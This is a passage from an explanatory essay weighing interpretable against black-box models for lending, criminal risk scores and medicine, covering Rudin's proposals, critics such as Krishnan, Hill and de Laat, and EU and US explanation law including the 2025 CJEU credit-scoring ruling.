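An error can matter more in a short rule list than in a weighted sum of many answers. If a clerk records four prior offences instead of three for a 30-year-old, the list's prediction changes to arrest, whereas one wrong answer might hardly change a weighted sum of 28. The list's advantage is that a defendant can check three facts and see whether correcting one would change the result. Rudin and colleagues cite people who received wrong COMPAS scores because of mistakes in their criminal records and had no way to get the decision corrected. But they also mention an error in a transparent scoring system that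 led to the release of a man who committed murder while on bail.

A judge also needs to know what a score leaves out. COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. The CORELS list leaves it out too, but anyone can see that by reading its four lines.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applicants for home equity credit lines and held a contest to predict who would repay. FICO asked entrants to build a black box and explain it. A team from IBM Research won the main prize with a short set of rules instead. Rudin's team at Duke University won a separate award for an additive model that combined ten small models, each covering one aspect of an applicant's credit history. Rudin and Joanna Radin wrote in 2019 that simple models and deep neural networks differed by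 less than 1% in accuracy on this data.

The contest is good evidence that a readable model can work for this kind of lending decision. Babbar and colleagues later found hundreds of nearly equivalent trees in the same data, which supports this. But the judges also assessed explanations, so the prizes don't show which entry was most accurate. One of the 23 features was itself a risk score. A rule that requires this score to be at least 75 is easy to apply, but it doesn't show the applicant how the score was calculated.

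Loan data can mislead a bank the way hospital data misled the pneumonia models. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose its loan officers approved low earners only when a relative guaranteed the loan, and nobody recorded the guarantee. The low earners who got loans might then default less often than average, and a program could learn the rule that low earners are safer borrowers. An experienced loan officer would probably question that rule on reading it. If the bank followed the rule and lent to low earners without guarantees, it could lose a lot of money.

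### New York's electricity grid

Rudin's interest in readable models grew out of a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The data included free-text repair tickets, accounting records for cables dating back to the 1890s, and results from a new manhole inspection programme. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Because the researchers could understand the results, they found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced. Correcting these improved performance significantly, and in the end the most accurate models were small ones with meaningful features.

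This supports Rudin's argument that benchmarks on fixed data miss a benefit of readable models. But she gives no figure for the improvement, and no second team used black boxes on the same data.

### Failures and successes of opaque models

Rudin also describes a failure during the 2018 California wildfires, when Google showed air quality predictions from a company called BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter's model rated the air as good when other sources rated it as dangerous and people were finding ash on their cars. Because the model is proprietary, outsiders can't tell whether the model or its data was at fault. The case is therefore a strong argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that a readable model would have done better with the same data.

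Opaque models have successes too. *Machine learning methods to predict 30-day hospital readmission outcome among US adults* compared several methods on national hospital records of pneumonia patients. A rule-based method performed about as well as ensembles of trees at predicting whether patients would return to hospital for any reason, but XGBoost was better at predicting whether they would return because of pneumonia. The study used past records, so it doesn't show whether the better predictions would have helped anyone.

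Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence from actual use. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by a neural network. The network marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. In results published in 2025, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the supported group and 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings in the supported group. The network was opaque, but radiologists could judge the marked areas for themselves. The trial didn't include a readable model, and rules about single pixels would have been a poor substitute for the network.

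## Arguments over when an interpretable model should be required

A bank is already free to use a four-line decision list, but a legal requirement for interpretable models would also bind a bank that prefers a random forest. Supporters of a requirement therefore have to show not only that interpretable models often work well, but also that leaving the choice to banks, hospitals and courts does harm that a milder rule wouldn't prevent.

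### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin proposes two possible laws. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling a black box anyway could count as false advertising. The milder one would require an organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The organisation could still use the black box, but its customers could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of interpretability.

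The strict law needs a definition of "equally well". Suppose the bank's forest gets 15% of loans wrong and a decision list gets 16% wrong, with only the list wrong on 3% of loans and only the forest wrong on 2%. In a test on 1,000 loans, the standard error of the gap between them is about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. With 10,000 loans, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the smaller test, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Rudin places it on the organisation, which should produce a black box only when no equally good transparent model exists. But nobody can prove that in general, because even an exact search covers only one kind of model, built from conditions that somebody chose. A regulator would probably have to accept evidence of a serious search instead.

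The reporting law avoids this problem but gives companies a reason not to search hard for a good interpretable model. A company that wants to sell a random forest could compare it with a hastily built decision tree. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to discourage this. That seems likely only where outsiders have the data, as they did in the FICO contest.

Rudin also says she has not yet found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. She adds that this depends on defining interpretability broadly and adapting the definition to each field. A broad definition makes the strict law easier to obey but weakens it, because a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with examples might then count as interpretable.

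### Facts outside the data

Rudin wants readable models partly because people often have relevant information that the model lacks. A judge may know that a crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests, and a loan officer may know that an applicant's sister will guarantee the loan. If the bank uses a decision list, the officer can see that it doesn't include guarantees and can decide to lend despite a refusal. If a forest gives the applicant a 48% chance of repaying, the officer can't easily tell how much the guarantee should raise that figure.

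A list of the model's inputs would solve part of this problem, even for a black box. It would show judges that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A readable model also doesn't always show how large an adjustment to make. The bank's rule list gives only "repay" or "default", so the officer still has to guess how much the guarantee matters. A points score is more useful because the officer can compare the guarantee with the points for other facts. The argument therefore supports publishing a model's inputs, and it supports some readable models more than others.

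### Who profits from secrecy

A company that charges for each prediction has little to sell once its customers can apply three rules by hand. Rudin sees no clear business model for the short list of rules that predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. She also points out that companies don't necessarily suffer for their mistakes. A prisoner could serve years too long because of an error in a complicated score, while the company that sold the score loses nothing. She compares such companies to the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. She proposes paying developers a lump sum for an interpretable model and then releasing it to the public.

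Companies reply that they can't afford to develop models that competitors may copy. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017) notes that some software firms prosper while publishing their code, but few companies accept this as a general practice. Rudin concedes that a law applied too broadly could drive companies away from problems where machine learning would help. A single payment also does not settle who would update the model when borrowers change.

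This argument supports a duty to publish models, which is different from a duty to make them readable.

### Proven reliability instead of explanation

The most direct objection to requiring interpretable models comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody can yet fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because of a theory about how the disease returned, which trials later refuted. On this view, a hospital should check whether a model has proved accurate at a specific task and use it only for that task. Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it leads to more wrong diagnoses.

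People who take this view also read the asthma case differently. The pneumonia models correctly predicted who would die under the care hospitals were giving. The mistake would have been to use them to predict who would survive without that care. A readable model might even encourage such mistakes, because people can easily read a clear rule as a statement about causes.

This is a strong argument against giving up accuracy, but the comparison with drugs is imperfect. Drugs normally go through trials on patients before doctors can prescribe them, but researchers tested most of the models in this debate only on past records. Reading the model exposed the asthma pattern without putting anyone at risk. A trial might also have exposed it, but only after some patients had been sent home.

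A model that is reliable in one hospital may not be reliable in another. Rudin describes a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. It could fail in a hospital with different equipment. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote regards opacity as a problem to the extent that it keeps models from working in new settings or clinicians and machines from making good joint decisions. On this view, interpretable models are one possible remedy, alongside post-hoc explanations and evidence of reliability.

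*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a black box behaves, justify their decisions and use the black box to make more accurate ones. So far, experiments give little support for the claim about accuracy.

### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Part of this dispute arises because people use "explanation" to mean two things. Gambhir and colleagues call a model interpretable if people can understand its structure, and explainable if they can connect what it has learned with existing knowledge of the subject. A physicist might follow every step of a model without being able to relate any of them to a law of physics.

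Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, ask whether an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it together explain the world. Suppose a forest predicts loan defaults very well, and a perfectly faithful explanation shows that it relies on job tenure. The bank still doesn't know whether staying in a job makes people more likely to repay, because cautious people may tend to do both.

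Oh and Jin argue that better accuracy and better fidelity can't close this gap. Accuracy measures how well predictions match outcomes, and fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the model, but neither involves a comparison with the process that produced the outcomes. An explanation can still suggest a hypothesis worth investigating, but only if established theory, similar systems or an experiment gives it some support.

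Oh and Jin accept that a model's excellent record is a good reason to believe its next prediction, but they deny that it is a reason to believe the model works in the same way as the thing it predicts. Their view counters the possible objection that a model with such a record must have captured something real.

They write about opaque models, but the same reasoning applies to rules. A decision list needs no separate explanation, so its fidelity isn't in doubt, yet a rule that predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma doesn't show why. It only gives a doctor who already knows about intensive care a chance to notice that something is wrong. Requiring interpretable models would therefore not provide causal knowledge. The difference between what a model predicts and what causes the outcome also matters to a rejected loan applicant. "You would have got the loan with debts of 34%"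 can be true of the bank's model even if reducing the debts would make this person no more likely to repay.

How well people need to understand a model depends on the task. According to Gambhir and colleagues, a neural network that imitates a slow physics simulation needs little interpretability, because physicists can check its output against the simulation's. A claim of a new discovery requires both an understanding of the model and a connection with existing knowledge.

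### Whether interpretability is the real aim

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a general black box problem. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms and that people usually want it as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or an end to discrimination. Focusing on interpretability, in her view, mistakes one possible solution for the problem. For example, a regulator can check whether a bank discriminates by comparing its decisions for similar men and women, without examining its model.

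Krishnan also separates the cause of a decision from its justification. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also titled *Against Interpretability*, quotes an example in which a person who is asked why they gave an answer describes their neurons firing. The description might be true, but it isn't the kind of reason the questioner wanted. A similar complaint applies to rules, since "Your debts are above 35%" explains a refusal without showing that 35% is a sensible or fair limit.

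But an applicant who knows the limit can at least ask the bank to defend it. Tests also find only the faults someone thought to look for, so a comparison by sex would not have revealed the pattern about asthma.

The vagueness of "interpretable" is a bigger problem for a law than for a research field, since a company has to know whether its model is legal. A regulator could limit the model's form, for example to ten rules with at most three conditions each. Companies could easily check whether they complied, but the limit would rule out a clear model with eleven rules while allowing a shorter one written in meaningless codes. Krishnan herself does not claim to have shown that people should abandon the concept of interpretability.

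### Whether people meet the same standard

Like black-box models, judges and loan officers are hard to understand. The reasons they give for a decision may be rationalisations that had little to do with how they reached it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are and therefore hold algorithms to too high a standard, one that human decision-makers couldn't meet. They still consider transparency an important aim.

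In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that opaque AI may be as transparent as people but denies that this settles the matter. Different people's thinking is opaque in similar ways, and people have long experience of how it goes wrong. AI systems learn from different data, pursue different goals and change quickly, so they may fail in unfamiliar ways. Hill's examples range from the destruction of humanity to new and better hidden forms of racial discrimination, which are more relevant to a bank. A prejudiced loan officer will probably be prejudiced in a familiar way, but a forest might disadvantage the same people through a combination of features that nobody thinks to check.

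Hill may exaggerate how uniform people are, since two loan officers can easily disagree about the same applicant. A simpler reason to expect more of a program is that its developers choose how to build it. A bank can't redesign a loan officer's brain, but it can replace a forest with a decision list. One program may also decide every application, so a single fault affects thousands of people. These replies justify a higher standard when meeting it requires giving up little accuracy or money, but they don't show how much of either it is worth giving up.

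### The cost of building a readable model

Finding a good short model is usually harder than training a black box. Rudin acknowledges that it takes computing time and knowledge of the subject, and that many organisations have no analysts who can do it. But she argues that for a high-stakes decision, the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model.

The computing part of this cost has fallen. Programs can now find nearly optimal trees for some tables in seconds, and language models can propose rules. But black boxes have become more convenient, because a tabular foundation model needs no training on the bank's data. Most of the remaining cost is paying people who know what the features mean and whether a rule is sensible. A large bank can easily afford that, but a small charity may not be able to.

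Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that organisations in many fields no longer have the choice Rudin describes, because they use large language models and can't replace them with decision trees. Leonelli doesn't accept post-hoc explanations as a substitute. Someone who challenges an explanation from LIME or SHAP is challenging an approximation, and succeeding would not show that the model was wrong.

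Leonelli would instead limit what the language model does. In a benefits office, it would read a claimant's documents and propose values for named facts, such as employment status, income and residency. A Bayesian network would then work out the result. This is a diagram of which facts depend on which others and how strongly, drawn up in this case by experts. A claimant could dispute a particular link in the diagram or a particular fact. For example, they could show that they were not employed, even if nobody could tell why the language model had recorded that they were. Leonelli admits that turning ordinary language into these fixed categories is an unsolved problem.

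### Gaming and trade secrets

Publishing a model may help people cheat it. De Laat contrasts predictions with ratings. A hotel that learns guests rate cleanliness can raise its score by cleaning its rooms, which is what everyone wants. But a tax evader who learns that large donations to charity attract inspectors can stop donating and keep evading tax.

Rudin answers that a system people can game was probably badly designed, since whatever improves a credit score should also make someone a better borrower. This is reasonable for a rule about debt if applicants pay off what they owe, but it fails if they move the debt to a relative for a month. A published threshold makes such a transfer easier, because someone with debts of 36% knows that moving one percentage point is enough.

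De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should normally see everything. Individuals would receive a report on the decision made about them, which he thinks would reveal little about the model. This is more plausible for a forest of decision trees than for a short decision list. The bank's list has only five conditions, and rejected applicants who compared their reports could probably work out all of them. De Laat nevertheless wants models that people can understand, either by design or through later explanation, even if they are somewhat less accurate.

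Restricting access also protects trade secrets, but it prevents defendants and applicants from checking the model themselves. They have to trust that the oversight body has done so.

### What the law requires

None of the main European and American rules on explanation requires an interpretable model. They differ in who can get an explanation and how much it has to contain.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. That person can contest the decision and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved". Rudin complained in 2019 that it was unclear whether such an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

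The Court of Justice of the European Union answered part of this question in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data got the same value. With these, she could have recalculated her score.

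The Court of Justice did not go as far as the expert, but it ruled that the woman was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A company must give this explanation even if its model is complicated. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

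The words "actually applied" suggest that a surrogate model isn't enough if it gets the same results from different features. But the Court also said that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough, and a bank can do that truthfully with a forest. Rudin thinks such counterfactual explanations generally don't suffice for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person. The ruling also means a readable form doesn't guarantee compliance. The bank's four lines would probably qualify as an explanation, but a printout of 175 overlapping rules might not.

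If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people affected by certain high-risk systems the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on a system's output, so it can apply even when a loan officer makes the final choice. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes that systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk.

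According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but a 2026 amendment postponed the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems. For credit scoring and similar uses, those rules now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those rules, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. However, it depends on the high-risk category, so it is uncertain whether anyone can rely on it before the classification rules start. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by the new date will generally be subject to the high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly.

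In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. De Laat also cites a 2003 law that requires credit bureaus to list, on request, the key factors that lowered a person's score. A lender with a black box can meet such duties if it can identify the real reasons. But a notice that gives "debt too high" as a reason is less useful than a rule, because the notice doesn't have to include the limit.

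### What the disagreement depends on

Both sides appeal to high stakes, so high stakes don't settle whether an interpretable model should be required. If a mistake can kill a patient, a hidden fault is more dangerous, but so is a less accurate model. Hardly anyone asks for a requirement when the stakes are low, as in film recommendations.

The size of the accuracy gap matters more. Rudin's strict law applies only when a readable model performs equally well, so the objection from medicine doesn't directly contradict it. The disagreement is over gaps of a percentage point or two. Suppose the bank's list makes 200 more mistakes than a forest on 10,000 applications, and the bank refuses 3,000 people. To make up for this, the list would have to help people correct 200 more wrong decisions than the forest and its explanations would. If all of these were refusals, they would be one in 15 of the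 bank's refusals. Nobody seems to have measured whether readable models help people correct that many more mistakes.

For photographs or free text, often no set of rules is as accurate as a neural network, so even the strict law would usually allow the network. A short rule list or an additive model may come close enough in accuracy on tabular data for the law to rule out a black box.

People also need explanations for different purposes. A rejected applicant may need only the true reason for the decision and what would have changed it. A loan officer deciding when to overrule the model needs to know where it stops being reliable. A developer looking for faults can use even an unreliable explanation. An auditor who has to certify that the model has no faults needs access to the model itself.
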